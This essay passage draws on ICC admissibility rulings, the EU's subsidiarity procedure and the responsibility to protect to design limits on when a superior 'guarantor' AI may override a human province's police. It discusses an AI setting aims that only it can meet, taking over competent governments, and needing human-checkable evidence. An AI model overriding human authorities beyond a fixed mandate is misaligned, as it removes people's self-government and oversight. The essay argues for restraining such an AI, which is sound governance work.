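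Al-Senussi's lawyers in The Hague appealed, calling it "wholly inconsistent" to treat the same judicial system as unavailable for one man and available for the other. The ICC appeal judges unanimously rejected this in July 2014 because each case depends on its own facts. In their view, weak control over prisons explained why Libya had so little evidence against Gaddafi, but it had not stopped investigators from building a case against Al-Senussi. They admitted that the judges in the Gaddafi case had not expressly cited the lack of evidence as a reason, so the appeal judges added part of this distinction themselves. They were also judging whether the conclusion was reasonable, which is an easier test to pass than whether it was correct.

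A stronger objection was that when a state has gathered enough evidence to prosecute, judges may conclude that it can obtain the necessary testimony, even though people who could clear the accused are too frightened to come forward. The appeal judges called this speculative because the defence had no evidence of a specific witness who was unwilling to testify. They added that Libyan investigators had recorded some material in Al-Senussi's favour. But Al-Senussi was in prison and had no lawyer in Libya, so he was poorly placed to find such witnesses and prove that they were afraid.

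On 24 July 2014, the appeal judges ruled that Libya was able to hold the trial. They considered only the facts as they stood in October 2013 and refused to look at later evidence. By the day of the ruling, rival militias had been fighting over the airport in Tripoli, the capital, for eleven days.

### What became of the two men

On 28 July 2015 a court in Tripoli sentenced both men and seven other former officials to death. Libya had amended its criminal procedure in 2014 to let defendants follow a trial by video link, but the court sentenced Gaddafi, who was still in Zintan, in absentia. The ICC judges had been right to doubt that the militia would give him up soon. But they had based part of their finding of inability on Libya's own rules, and a state can change its rules. A province that measures itself against its own police regulations could also change them, for better or worse.

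The UN human rights office criticised the verdicts at once, and a UN report in 2017 concluded that the trial had not met international standards. Defence lawyers had struggled to meet their clients in private, and prosecution witnesses had not testified in court. These flaws are awkward for the Al-Senussi decision. The judges had correctly predicted that he would get a lawyer and a trial. They had also noted the lack of witness protection and decided that it would not prevent the proceedings. The proceedings did go ahead, but because the prosecution's witnesses never appeared, the trial is little evidence of whether the state could have protected them.

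The Prosecutor can ask for a review under the Statute if new facts remove the basis for finding a case inadmissible, but did not do so after the death sentences. The *Al-Senussi* appeal had already settled that even a seriously unfair trial does not normally make a state unwilling in the legal sense.

The finding of inability did little to bring Gaddafi to trial in The Hague, because the militia that kept him from Tripoli didn't surrender him to the ICC either. In June 2017 the militia announced that it had released him under an amnesty law. He then argued at the ICC that Libya had already tried him, but the court rejected this because a sentence passed in his absence was not final. Gunmen killed him in Zintan in February 2026. Al-Senussi was still in prison in Tripoli ten years after the verdict.

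### Edmond Beina and the court in Bangui

The Central African Republic openly admitted its inability from the start. Its government referred the situation to the ICC in May 2014, while armed groups were killing civilians across the country. "We did not have the capacity to judge" at the time, the justice minister, Arnaud Djoubaye Abazène, recalled in *A courts' chase in Bangui*, an article on the international justice news site JusticeInfo.

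The country later gained a court for such crimes, the Special Criminal Court in Bangui, the capital. It began operations in 2018 with international and Central African judges and prosecutors, according to Human Rights Watch's *Central African Republic* (2025). By July 2025 it had issued verdicts in three trials. The minister argued that the country now had the material capacity and the will to prosecute.

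The test case was Edmond Beina, a local leader of the anti-balaka, militias that attacked Muslim civilians during the conflict. The ICC issued a secret warrant for him in December 2018 over crimes around the town of Guen in early 2014, including murder, extermination and rape. In January 2020 the prosecutor in Bangui asked for an investigation of the same events. The Bangui court's police unit arrested Beina on 16 June 2024. JusticeInfo's *CAR's Special Court wants to live on* reports that the ICC had supplied the information needed to find him. Both courts then wanted to try him, and according to the article, the Bangui court planned to add him to a case that already had five defendants.

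The Central African Republic challenged the admissibility of the ICC's case against Edmond Beina in October 2024 and filed 232 annexes in support, according to the ICC's *Order on the reclassification of the warrant of arrest for Edmond Beina* (2024). Kenya had filed 29 annexes. The proceedings in Bangui advanced while the ICC's judges were considering the challenge. Investigating judges closed the Guen investigation on 6 December 2024 and referred it for trial, according to the Cour pénale spéciale's *Clôture de l'instruction préparatoire de l'affaire dite « Guen »* (2024). In July 2025 judges in Bangui sent the case against Beina and two other anti-balaka leaders to trial.

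On 12 September 2025 the ICC judges ruled the case inadmissible because the Central African Republic was willing and able to investigate and prosecute it. Beina appealed, arguing that the government had not brought its challenge at the "earliest opportunity" and that the proceedings in Bangui lacked independence and impartiality, according to a summary by the American Society of International Law. The Appeals Chamber rejected all five of his grounds on 11 March 2026, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators.

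The bigger threat to the trial was probably a lack of money, which neither of those two objections concerned. The Bangui court cut a quarter of its staff, many of them foreign experts, in August and September 2025, the same weeks in which the ICC judges found the country able. Amnesty International's *CAR* (2026), published in February, warned that the court might close that year. Only the European Union had pledged money for 2026, and the UN could not guarantee its planned contribution. Amnesty added that the ordinary national courts lacked the resources to take over the work. When the Appeals Chamber confirmed the ruling a month later, the country's ability to try Beina depended on one institution whose budget for the year was uncertain.

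The trial went ahead anyway. JusticeInfo's *Special Criminal Court* reports that judges questioned Beina and three co-defendants, and that all four pleaded not guilty. One other co-defendant had fled and another had died. The prosecution had brought about 20 witnesses to Bangui, and the number rose to around 40 during the trial. Closing arguments began at the end of August 2026.

The Beina ruling implies that a state can count as able without being self-sufficient, since foreign judges and donors helped to keep the Bangui court running. This suggests that a guarantor AI should not treat a province as unable merely because it would need borrowed helicopters to retake the villages. But someone must be willing to lend the helicopters, and the province would count as able only while the loan lasts.

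### Tasks, records and forecasts

In the Libyan decisions, the judges broke ability down into tasks, so an outsider can follow their reasoning even though they gave no formula for the vague terms "collapse" and "unavailability". The government had to get a particular man out of Zintan, interview two particular prisoners and find a lawyer. Anyone with access to the facts could tell whether it had done these things, even without an opinion on the Libyan judiciary.

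The judges could take most of the tasks from Libya's code of criminal procedure. No such code exists for stopping a massacre, so a guarantor AI would need another source, and the obvious one is the province's own plan. If the police chief says that his units will assemble at noon, reach the river by evening and take the bridge overnight, he has listed the tasks himself. A guarantor that wrote its own list could easily include things that only a guarantor can do, such as disabling every vehicle within the hour.

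The ICC also made Libya prove its claims, which was reasonable because Libya held the records. In December 2012 the judges asked it for evidence including orders and internal reports from the investigation, witness statements and recordings of intercepted calls, and listed questions about the state's capacity. Libya later complained that nobody had told it how strong the evidence had to be, and the appeal judges answered that the December guidance was detailed enough. Libya had suggested that the judges come to Tripoli to inspect the case file, but they did not go. For the Gaddafi decision, they disregarded everything the parties filed after 4 March 2013.

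A court needs a cut-off date, but a guarantor could read the whole file as soon as the province opened it, so it would have less excuse for treating a missing document as proof of inability. The province should also not always bear the burden of proof. If the guarantor has intercepted messages showing that half the officers will refuse to march, it has better evidence than the chief, who can hardly rebut messages he has never seen. The ICC's rule works because the state usually knows most about its own proceedings, but a very capable AI would often know more than the province.

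Even with good records, the judges had to decide how serious an obstacle was. They counted Gaddafi's eighteen months beyond the government's reach as inability, but not the more than a year that al-Senussi had spent in government custody without a lawyer. They treated the lack of witness protection as a real obstacle in Gaddafi's case and a tolerable weakness in al-Senussi's, because they weighed it together with the evidence that investigators had already collected. That is probably sensible, but a government reading the two decisions could tell which problems to fix and still not predict which one would lose it the case.

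The judges also had to make forecasts, and in both cases they relied heavily on what the government had done so far. They discounted Libya's promise to move Gaddafi because its earlier efforts had produced nothing, and they trusted its promise about Al-Senussi's lawyer partly because the rest of his case was progressing. A guarantor could judge the police chief in the same way if his force had retaken towns before, or had repeatedly failed to. It would have much less evidence if the police had never fought a militia, and in most provinces they probably haven't.

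## The European Union's test: is the lower level insufficient, and would the higher level do better?

The judges in the Libyan cases never asked whether the International Criminal Court would hold a better trial than Libya's courts, so a state with mediocre courts can keep its case. Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union does require such a comparison, but only as one of two conditions that must both hold before the Union may act. The insufficiency condition is that the member states cannot "sufficiently" achieve the aim, and the comparative condition is that the Union can achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects" of the action. If member states fight forest fires badly but a Union fire service would do no better, the comparative condition fails. If they fight fires adequately, the insufficiency condition fails even if a Union service would be slightly better.

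Short summaries of the principle tend to omit the condition that the lower level be insufficient. According to *Principle of subsidiarity*, a glossary entry on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal website, the Union does not act "unless it is more effective" than national, regional or local authorities. Under that wording, a slightly better fire service could take over from an adequate one.

Proportionality is a separate principle that limits how far the Union may go once it is allowed to act. A UK government review describes subsidiarity as the choice of who should act, and proportionality as the rule that whoever acts should do no more than the objective requires. In the province, subsidiarity would determine whether the guarantor may deal with the militia at all. If it may, proportionality would determine whether it can only disable the militia's trucks or can also patrol the villages for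 a year.

### Eight weeks to object

The European Commission, the Union's executive, proposes most EU laws. Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, national parliaments have been able to object to a proposal on subsidiarity grounds before it becomes law. The procedure, known as the early warning system, is in Protocol No 2 to the EU treaties:

1. The Commission sends the draft law to every national parliament and explains why it complies with subsidiarity.
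2. Each parliament or chamber has eight weeks to send a "reasoned opinion" explaining why it does not comply.
3. Each country has two votes, and in a country with two chambers each chamber has one. The 27 member states therefore have 54 votes.
4. If the objections reach a third of the votes (18), the Commission must review its proposal. For proposals on freedom, security and justice, a quarter (14) is enough. This is a "yellow card". The Commission may then keep, change or withdraw the proposal, but it must give reasons.

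There is also an "orange card". If objections reach a majority of the national parliaments' votes and the Commission still keeps its proposal, either the Council, where national governments vote, or the European Parliament can stop it on subsidiarity grounds. Objections have never reached that majority.

The eight weeks start only when every parliament has the draft in all the official languages. For a proposal dated 16 July 2025, the European Commission's *Transmission pursuant to Protocol (No 2) to the Treaty on European Union* (2025), a routine letter, opened the period on 4 September. This rule is fairer than the one Kenya faced at the ICC, under which a state could count as inactive for not investigating suspects it had not known about.

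National parliaments have shown three yellow cards. There were 28 member states, and so 56 votes, at the time of the second and third.

| Proposal | Votes against | Votes needed | Commission's response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Monti II" regulation on the right to strike, 2012 | 19 of 54 | 18 | Withdrew it | The proposal lapsed |
| European Public Prosecutor's Office, 2013 | 18 of 56 | 14 | Kept it | Twenty member states agreed in 2017 to set up the office without the others |
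| Revised rules on workers posted to another member state, 2016 | 22 of 56 | 19 | Kept it | The revision became law in 2018 |

Even the one withdrawal was not a clear win for subsidiarity. Rost recounts that the Commission did not accept the parliaments' objections and said it was withdrawing Monti II because the proposal lacked political support in the Council. The legal scholars Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat argued that the parliaments had largely attacked the proposal's political merits anyway. The 2016 objections also followed economic interests. Ten of the eleven countries behind them were in central and eastern Europe, where many firms sent workers to richer member states and stood to lose from stricter pay rules. The Commission answered that posting workers abroad is a cross-border matter by definition.

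Parliaments now object much less often. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) counts 65 reasoned opinions in 2016 and only 14 in 2024, six of them from the Swedish parliament. No proposal in 2024 drew more than six votes, one short of the seven needed for the joint reply the Commission has promised objectors. In 2025 there were 18 reasoned opinions, according to IPEX, the platform parliaments use to exchange EU documents, and no proposal drew more than two. That year parliaments also filed 377 contributions to the "political dialogue", an informal exchange with the Commission that has no thresholds.

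In November 2025 the European Parliament called the procedure too cumbersome and proposed twelve weeks instead of eight. The European Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on Principles of subsidiarity* (2026) that formal changes to the mechanism would require treaty change.

The fall in objections could mean that the Commission has become more careful, or that parliaments have given up on a procedure in which the Commission judges objections to its own proposals. The numbers alone don't show which, but a parliament that doesn't object may still disagree. France's National Assembly sent no reasoned opinion on the EU's new asylum regulation, then asked the EU's top court to annul it. A guarantor should be slow to treat a province's silence as consent, particularly if the guarantor itself would rule on any objection.

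In 2024, Irish, Maltese and Swedish legislators objected to common rules for calculating the taxable income of large groups of companies. The Commission's replies included an estimate that the rules could cut compliance costs by up to 65%. This is a good argument that the Union would do better, but it doesn't show that national tax systems are insufficient.

The second dispute concerned transparency rules for lobbying on behalf of non-EU countries. The Hungarian parliament said that existing national rules were sufficient and that almost half the member states had none. At the ICC, a state that does nothing loses its priority, but inaction is much weaker evidence of failure in ordinary legislation, where a state may have no rule because it thinks it doesn't need one. The ICC's treatment of inaction suits a guarantor better, because no government can reasonably decide that a massacre needs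 no response.

### Who chooses the aim

The Court of Justice of the European Union can annul a law that breaches subsidiarity, but as of mid-2026 it had never done so. In practice it asks whether the EU's legislators could reasonably conclude that Union action was needed, and leaves them wide discretion.

In 1996 the European Court of Justice ruled on a British challenge to the directive that limits working hours. The judges reasoned that once the Council had found it necessary to improve workers' protection and to harmonise conditions across the Community (now the Union), achieving this "necessarily presupposes Community-wide action". If the aim is the same minimum rules everywhere, no single country can achieve it, however well it protects its own workers.

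In a case the Court decided in 2015, Estonia argued that the legislators behind a directive on company accounts had not considered its situation, including its advanced electronic administration. The Court answered that the question was whether the Union as a whole could achieve the aim better, and that subsidiarity does not limit the Union's powers based on any individual member state's situation. A country that has already solved the problem can therefore still come under the common rule.

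That may be acceptable for accounting law, which has to apply across a single market. It would be a bad rule for a guarantor dealing with a militia, because a province with good police could lose control of its own affairs when its neighbours' police are poor. The ICC avoids this by deciding each case separately. Dangerous projects are harder, since one badly supervised laboratory can put every province at risk.

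Gareth Davies, a scholar of EU law, argued in a 2006 article, *Subsidiarity: The Wrong Idea, in the Wrong Place, at the Wrong Time*, that the subsidiarity test takes the Union's goals as given and settles only who should carry them out. He argued that the real conflict is usually over whether a common goal is worth the loss of national autonomy, which the test doesn't address. Davies thought proportionality was the better tool because it allows the goal to be weighed against what the member states lose.

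The French asylum case, the first that a national parliament has brought under the Protocol, raises the same issue. The regulation obliges member states to help those under migratory pressure by taking in asylum seekers, paying money or giving other support. Ćapeta (2026), in *Conclusioni dell'avvocata generale Tamara Ćapeta*, sets out the arguments. The Council objected that the Assembly had not shown how member states could achieve the regulation's aims better than the Union. The Assembly replied that the aims themselves were the problem, because a common asylum policy endangered essential functions of the state. The Council answered that the treaties themselves provide for a common policy. The Commission added that subsidiarity calls into question only the decision to pursue the legislators' aims through this particular law, not the aims themselves. Davies would agree that the law works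 this way, and this is his criticism of it.

The Council's answer is still a reasonable reply to him. The member states had a say in the goal because they wrote the common policy into the treaties and ratified them. The principle of conferral also limits the Union to the powers they gave it. But treaty goals are broad, and the Union's institutions turn them into specific aims, then judge the member states against those aims.

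A June 2026 opinion by Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, whose advice does not bind the judges, would narrow this gap. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026), she thinks harmonisation can be a tool for reaching a goal but should not be the goal itself. She would require the institutions to explain, in terms specific to each law, why the Union needs to act. She found their reasons for the asylum regulation sound and advised the judges, who had yet to rule, to dismiss the case.

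The Court has been more demanding about evidence under proportionality than under subsidiarity. In October 2024 it annulled a rule that required trucks working across borders to return to their home country every eight weeks. The legislators had added the rule during negotiations and could not produce the basic facts on which they had assessed its effects. Because they had not shown that they had checked whether the rule was proportionate, the judges did not have to decide that question themselves. A court could likewise require a guarantor to produce the facts behind its finding that human institutions had failed. The court would not need to be as clever as the guarantor to do this, provided people could check those facts.

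A guarantor could also choose an aim that the province cannot meet. If the aim is to stop the killing in the two villages, the police might achieve it. If the aim is to disarm the militia within the hour, or to ensure that nobody else is hurt, only the guarantor can achieve it, and the province is insufficient by definition. Whoever writes the mandate should state the aim in terms that a competent human government could meet, and the guarantor should not be free to tighten it later.

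### Why a superior guarantor makes the comparison idle

Let *d* be the probability that the domain stops the harm in time, *g* the probability that the guarantor would, and *s* the lowest probability that counts as sufficient. A rule on the European model lets the guarantor act only if the domain is insufficient (*d* < *s*) and the guarantor would do better (*g* > *d*).

If the guarantor meets the standard it applies to people, so that *g* is at least *s*, then any domain that falls below *s* also falls below *g*. The comparative condition therefore holds whenever the insufficiency condition does, even if the guarantor isn't better than people at everything.

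Suppose the police in three provinces would stop a militia with probabilities of 95%, 75% and 30%, and a guarantor would succeed 99% of the time. The standard for sufficiency is 80%. Under a purely comparative test, the guarantor would take over in all three provinces. Under the insufficiency condition alone, it would take over only in the second and third, and adding the comparative condition changes nothing. Rost warns that a superior agent trivially satisfies the requirement of "demonstrated incapacity." That is true if people measure incapacity against the agent, but not if they measure it against a fixed standard, which the first province meets no matter how good the guarantor is.

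Requiring a clear margin, for example that the guarantor be at least 20 percentage points more likely to succeed, would protect the province only until the guarantor improved enough. If the guarantor succeeds 90% of the time and the province 75%, the gap is 15 points and the province keeps control. If an upgrade then takes the guarantor to 99%, the gap is 24 points and the province loses control, although its police are as good as they were before. Under the night-watchman proposal the AI keeps improving itself, so a rule with a margin would slowly raise the standard that every government in the world has to meet.

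Read strictly, the treaty's wording offers a better way to restrain even a vastly superior guarantor. The Union must be able to do better "by reason of the scale or effects" of the action, so greater skill alone is not enough. Disarming the militia would fail this test, because the guarantor can do it thanks to its speed and information, which have little to do with the size of the problem. Action against a virus that could spread worldwide would pass easily.

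But this reading restrains the guarantor in the wrong cases. It would keep the guarantor out of a massacre inside one province, however ineffective the police were, because all the victims live there. Its defenders could reply that atrocities affect people elsewhere, since refugees cross borders and the whole world has an interest in preventing genocide. But then every atrocity would meet the test, and the clause would no longer restrain the guarantor.

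The comparative condition still has a modest use when the guarantor might make things worse. The militia's commanders might surrender to a priest they know but shoot their hostages if machines appear on the bridge. Then *g* could be lower than *d*, and even a failing province should keep responsibility for the matter. The condition protects people from harmful interventions of this kind, but it does not stop the guarantor from overriding a reasonably competent government when doing so would help.

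Only the insufficiency condition can therefore restrain the guarantor, and it can do so only if the standard for sufficiency does not depend on what the guarantor can achieve. European experience supports part of this conclusion. The word "sufficiently" loses its force when the higher level defines the aim, and the Commission readily answers objections by pointing to efficiency. The rest is inference, because the EU has never had a higher level that was better at nearly everything.

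### Victims of a barely adequate domain

A comparative test seems to protect victims better. Suppose the police chief's plan has an 85% chance of working, with about 10 more deaths before his units take the villages, and a 15% chance of failing, with about 200 more. The expected toll is 8.5 plus 30, or about 38 deaths, and the guarantor could probably keep it close to zero. If the fixed standard is an 80% chance of success, the province passes, and the guarantor stands by while people it could easily have saved die.

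The usual defence of restraint, that police who never get to act will lose the ability, works only if the guarantor may one day fail, misjudge or change its aims. A guarantor that stayed reliable would stop the next massacre too, so the loss of ability would lead to few deaths. But its builders would be foolish to assume it will stay reliable. If every province had let its police decay by the time it stopped being so, all of them would be exposed at once.

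Another defence appeals to the value of self-government rather than to the number of lives saved. Rost takes from the philosopher Andreas Føllesdal a distinction between two justifications for subsidiarity. The first is efficient allocation, which places a task at the lowest level that can perform it effectively. The second holds that self-government is valuable in itself, so communities should decide the matters that mainly affect them even if someone else would decide them better. Rost notes that the allocation argument supports giving a superior AI the tasks that exceed what human institutions can do. The case for leaving a competent province alone therefore has to rest mostly on self-government.

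That argument is weak in the case of the two villages. The people who benefit from the province's self-government are mostly in the majority, and the people it harms belong to a minority whom the police may be slow to save. Minority members might well prefer the guarantor. The argument is even weaker for a project that could start a pandemic, because most of the people at risk live in other domains and have no vote in the one where the project is based.

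So the objection is partly right. If a failure could mean two hundred deaths, an 85% chance of success may be too low, and for a possible pandemic even 99% may be. Setting a higher standard for graver harms answers much of the objection, and the domain still has a target that doesn't move when the guarantor improves. But under any standard below the guarantor's own performance, people will sometimes die whom the guarantor could have saved.

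The guarantor can use its greater ability to reduce that loss without taking over. If it lends the police chief intelligence and transport, his chance of success might rise from 85% to 97%, with the province still in charge. Even when the gap between the two levels doesn't justify a takeover, it is a good reason to offer help.

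## Stopping atrocities in progress: manifest failure and the time a domain gets to act

The ICC can usually wait for a state to act. If the state investigates for a year and then drops the matter, the Prosecutor can still charge the suspect, although some witnesses may have died or disappeared. A guarantor that waits for a province's police to act may have nobody left to protect. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys from Srebrenica, most of them within a week. The 1994 genocide in Rwanda killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days. That is roughly 5,000 a day, or about 150,000 in the month that the Rome Statute gives a state to answer a notice from the Prosecutor.

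A state could also run an exemplary investigation of one massacre, and so keep the case, while the same militia carried out another the next day. The responsibility to protect is the closest thing in international practice to a test of whether anyone is protecting the people at risk of the next attack.

### From "unwilling or unable" to "manifestly failing"

Under the responsibility to protect (R2P), each state accepts a duty to protect its own people from mass atrocities. Other states accept a duty to help it and, in the worst cases, to step in through the United Nations. R2P is a political commitment rather than a treaty. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* traces it to the 1990s, when the world failed to prevent atrocities in Rwanda and the Balkans and NATO then used force over Kosovo, which many states considered illegal. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, challenged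 states to find common ground, and Canada set up an international commission to look for it. In 2001 the commission proposed that a "residual responsibility" passes to other states when a state is "clearly either unwilling or unable" to protect its people, or is itself committing the atrocities.

The commission's report, which the International Development Research Centre (2001) published, set six criteria for military intervention:

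- There must be large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, either under way or about to happen.
- The main purpose must be to stop or prevent human suffering.
- Force must be a last resort.
- It must be the minimum needed, in scale, duration and intensity.
- It must have a reasonable chance of success and be unlikely to do more harm than inaction.
- The right body must authorise it, preferably the UN Security Council.

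The commission thought the last-resort condition was met if there were reasonable grounds for believing that peaceful options would not have worked. It did not require trying every option first, since there is often no time for that. A guarantor would need the same allowance, because having to try mediation, then sanctions, then threats could take a week.

World leaders adopted a narrower version in September 2005. In paragraph 139 of the UN General Assembly's *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005), they declared themselves ready to act through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities are "manifestly failing" to protect their populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing or crimes against humanity. The 2001 report, as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Responsibility to protect*, also covered "overwhelming natural or environmental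 catastrophes" that a state could not or would not cope with.

Unlike "unwilling" or "unable", "manifestly failing" describes a state's failure without explaining it. "Manifestly" also requires the failure to be plain to outsiders, so the state should get the benefit of any real doubt. Read literally, the present tense makes the 2005 test slower to meet than the commission's, because it is hard to say a government is failing before anyone has died.

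This would help a guarantor in some cases and hurt it in others. It could act without first establishing the chief's intent, but it would still need to know the cause before choosing a response, since trucks would solve the problem for a force that lacks them but not for a complicit one. The phrase "manifestly failing" also doesn't settle whether the guarantor could act on the first morning in the province. Someone who judges by results would say that a government with eighty dead in two villages is manifestly failing, while someone who judges by the response would point to the units on their way. The leaders promised that their own action would be "timely and decisive", but they did not specify how long a government gets before its failure is manifest.

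States also did not promise to act every time. They often cite the principle, and the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *R2P References in United Nations General Assembly Resolutions* (2025) lists 45 resolutions that refer to it up to 22 December 2025. But according to Global Issues' *Responsibility to Protect* (2025), the Secretary-General told states in June 2025 that responses are often "too little, too late, inconsistent, or undermined by double standards".

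### Kenya in 2008 and Libya in 2011

On 30 December 2007 Kenya's electoral commission declared that President Mwai Kibaki had won re-election. Supporters of his rival, Raila Odinga, believed the count was fraudulent, and violence spread along ethnic lines. It killed more than 1,100 people and drove hundreds of thousands from their homes. The African Union sent a panel of mediators led by Annan, who had left the UN by then. He reached Nairobi on 22 January 2008. On 28 February Kibaki and Odinga signed an agreement to share power, with Odinga as prime minister, and the violence largely stopped.

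Annan later said he had seen the crisis in terms of R2P, with a government unable to contain it. But no outside body had to make a formal finding against Kenya, and nobody sent troops. The mediators worked on the dispute over the presidency, which more police could not have settled. The agreement still came sixty days after the election result was announced, and hundreds of people had died before Annan arrived. Mediation worked in Kenya partly because the killing was slow enough to leave time for it.

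In Libya, protests against Muammar Gaddafi began in mid-February 2011, and his forces fired on the crowds. On 26 February the Security Council unanimously imposed an arms embargo and sanctions and referred Libya to the ICC. Government troops still advanced on Benghazi, the rebels' main city, and Gaddafi said in a broadcast that his troops would show no mercy. On 17 March the Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, short of a foreign occupation. Ten members voted in favour, none voted against, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. French aircraft struck two days later, and the advance on Benghazi stopped.

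The air campaign continued for another seven months. In April the American, British and French leaders wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. Rebels took Tripoli in August with NATO's air support and killed Gaddafi on 20 October. Defenders of the campaign argued that civilians would never be safe from a government willing to attack them. Russia, China, Brazil, India and South Africa objected that the Council had authorised the protection of civilians and NATO had used that authority to change the regime. In 2016 a parliamentary committee concluded that the British government had not properly verified the threat to civilians and that a limited intervention had drifted into regime change. Nobody can know what would have happened in Benghazi without the strikes, so the dispute about the threat may never be settled.

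Brazil answered in November 2011 with a paper on "responsibility while protecting". It proposed that states exhaust peaceful means before using force, that the Security Council limit the legal basis, operations and duration of any force, and that the Council monitor how states carry out its resolutions. It also proposed that force cause as little violence as possible and never more harm than it was meant to prevent. Critics objected that, under the strict sequence, a government could keep killing while diplomats worked through the earlier steps. Brazil later explained that it meant a logical order rather than a timetable. With that correction, the proposal seems sound. The Council had acted fairly quickly over Benghazi, but it had set no date for its permission to expire.

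### Article 18: notice, a month, and a review

R2P has no timetable, but the ICC does. The full text appears in CJAD's *Rome Statute Art. 18*, an entry in a database on cooperation with the Court. It applies when a member state refers a situation or the Prosecutor opens an investigation independently, though not when the Security Council makes the referral, as it did with Libya. The procedure runs as follows:

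1. The Prosecutor notifies all member states, and any other state that would normally have jurisdiction, that an investigation is opening. The notice can be confidential, and the Prosecutor can hold back information to protect people or evidence or to stop suspects from fleeing.
2. Within one month, a state may reply that it is investigating the same kind of acts, or has done so, and ask the Prosecutor to defer.
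3. The Prosecutor must then defer to the state, unless the judges authorise the ICC investigation.
4. The Prosecutor may review a deferral after six months, or at any time if circumstances change significantly because the state is unwilling or unable to investigate genuinely. In the meantime the Prosecutor may ask for progress reports.

The chapter *Article 18* recounts that this provision entered the draft at the urging of the United States, less than four months before negotiators finalised the Statute. Stigen (2017) explains in an introductory lecture, *ICC Statute Article 18*, that the Prosecutor must consider whether the matter is admissible before sending a notice. The month after the notice therefore gives a state the chance to correct the Prosecutor's provisional judgement.

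The words "at any time" are the most useful ones for a guarantor, because a deferral that ends early if circumstances change could work on any timescale. If the police chief has until tomorrow evening to act and half his units turn back at noon, the guarantor should not have to wait until evening.

### How closely the state's work must match

A state that asks for a deferral must show that its own investigations and prosecutions cover what the Prosecutor intends to investigate. In the Kenyan case, the International Criminal Court required the same suspect and substantially the same conduct, but the Prosecutor gives states notice before choosing suspects. The court's *Judgment on the appeal of the Republic of the Philippines* (2023) set the test for this earlier stage. The state must show that its investigations and prosecutions are advancing, that they cover the same groups or categories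 of people, including the same "patterns and forms of criminality", and that they "sufficiently mirror" the Prosecutor's intended investigation.

The investigation concerned killings in the Philippine government's "war on drugs". The government asked for a deferral in November 2021 and submitted four lists totaling 302 cases. Only eight came with documents showing possible investigation or prosecution, and two of those fell outside the period under investigation. Investigators had apparently dismissed another two, whose files were incomplete. That left four cases with steps the judges might count as concrete.

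The Philippines complained that it could not mirror an investigation whose scope was still vague. The majority replied that the notice, together with the decision authorising the investigation, was specific enough. The two dissenting judges disagreed about whether the Court still had jurisdiction after the Philippines had left it. The majority was surely right on the evidence, since a list of case numbers doesn't show that anyone has interviewed a witness.

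Venezuela's government referred to 17,000 investigations, but according to the International Criminal Court's *Situation in the Bolivarian Republic of Venezuela I* (2024), these concerned isolated acts by low-level perpetrators. The Prosecutor was looking at possible crimes against humanity, which involve a widespread or systematic attack carried out under a policy. Nobody in Venezuela had examined whether the detentions and assaults formed a pattern. The appeal judges unanimously held that a state must investigate the facts behind a charge of crimes against humanity, whatever it calls the crime.

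That ruling also applies well to prevention. If the province's police arrest forty gunmen but the commander who chooses the next village remains free, the killing will go on. A guarantor should ask whether the province's plan addresses the source of the harm.

These timetables are too slow for stopping atrocities in progress. The Philippines waited more than twenty months from its deferral request to the final ruling, and Venezuela waited more than twenty-six months from its notice. In Venezuela's case, the judges confirmed that the Prosecutor has no deadline for asking them to authorise an investigation. A guarantor would need a deadline for answering a domain's plan, or the police could lose half a day not knowing whether they were still in charge.

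### Was Israel owed a second notice?

In 2018 Palestine made a referral to the ICC covering crimes committed on its territory since 13 June 2014, with no end date. The Prosecutor opened an investigation in March 2021 and notified Israel, which is not a member of the Court. Israel answered that the Court had no jurisdiction and that its own legal system investigated all allegations rigorously. When the Prosecutor asked whether this was a request for a deferral, Israel repeated its position and did not request one.

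After Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and the start of the war in Gaza, seven states sent the Prosecutor new referrals. On 1 May 2024 Israel did ask for a deferral, but the Prosecutor refused because the one-month deadline had passed in 2021. He applied for arrest warrants on 20 May. Israel asked the judges to order a fresh notice, but on 21 November they refused and issued warrants for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant. The International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of the State of Israel* (2025), dated 15 December, upheld the refusal by three votes to two.

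The majority reasoned that the 2021 notice already covered an armed conflict because it listed war crimes, which can occur only in armed conflict. The notice had mentioned the 2014 fighting in Gaza as an example of the alleged crimes, but did not limit the investigation to that year. The later allegations involved the same types of conflict, territories and alleged parties, and the judges saw "a continuity in pattern", even though circumstances had shifted somewhat. They added that a Prosecutor opening an investigation cannot foresee every crime, and may investigate later ones that are sufficiently linked to the original crisis. They read the seven states' referrals as calls to speed up the existing investigation, since both documents relied on the 2018 referral.

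The two dissenters would have sent the question back to the lower judges, who in their view had given no proper reasons for rejecting Israel's argument about the new referrals. Neither held that Israel was owed a new notice. Ibáñez Carranza (2025), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza*, also found that the Prosecutor had skipped a required step by not reporting those referrals to the Court's Presidency. She thought complementarity called for "particular rigour" where a state had never joined the Court. Judge Solomy Balungi Bossa, the other dissenter, could not tell why the lower judges had decided as they did. Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze voted with the majority but wrote that a Prosecutor must keep assessing whether a notice needs updating, especially when much time has passed or the pattern of crimes has changed.

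The fullest criticism, Just Security's *Hollowing Out Complementarity*, accepts that the Prosecutor may investigate new events under an old referral. It separates that question from whether the old notice gave the state enough information to run a matching investigation, while the majority treated the two together. The 2021 notice covered West Bank settlements, the 2014 fighting and clashes at the Gaza border in 2018. It did not mention starvation, which became central to the warrants, or any crime against humanity. By August 2024 the Israeli army had reported 74 criminal investigations arising from the war, and the Court never compared them with the Prosecutor's. The article argues that, on the majority's approach, a state that lets one month pass early in a long conflict loses this protection for everything that follows.

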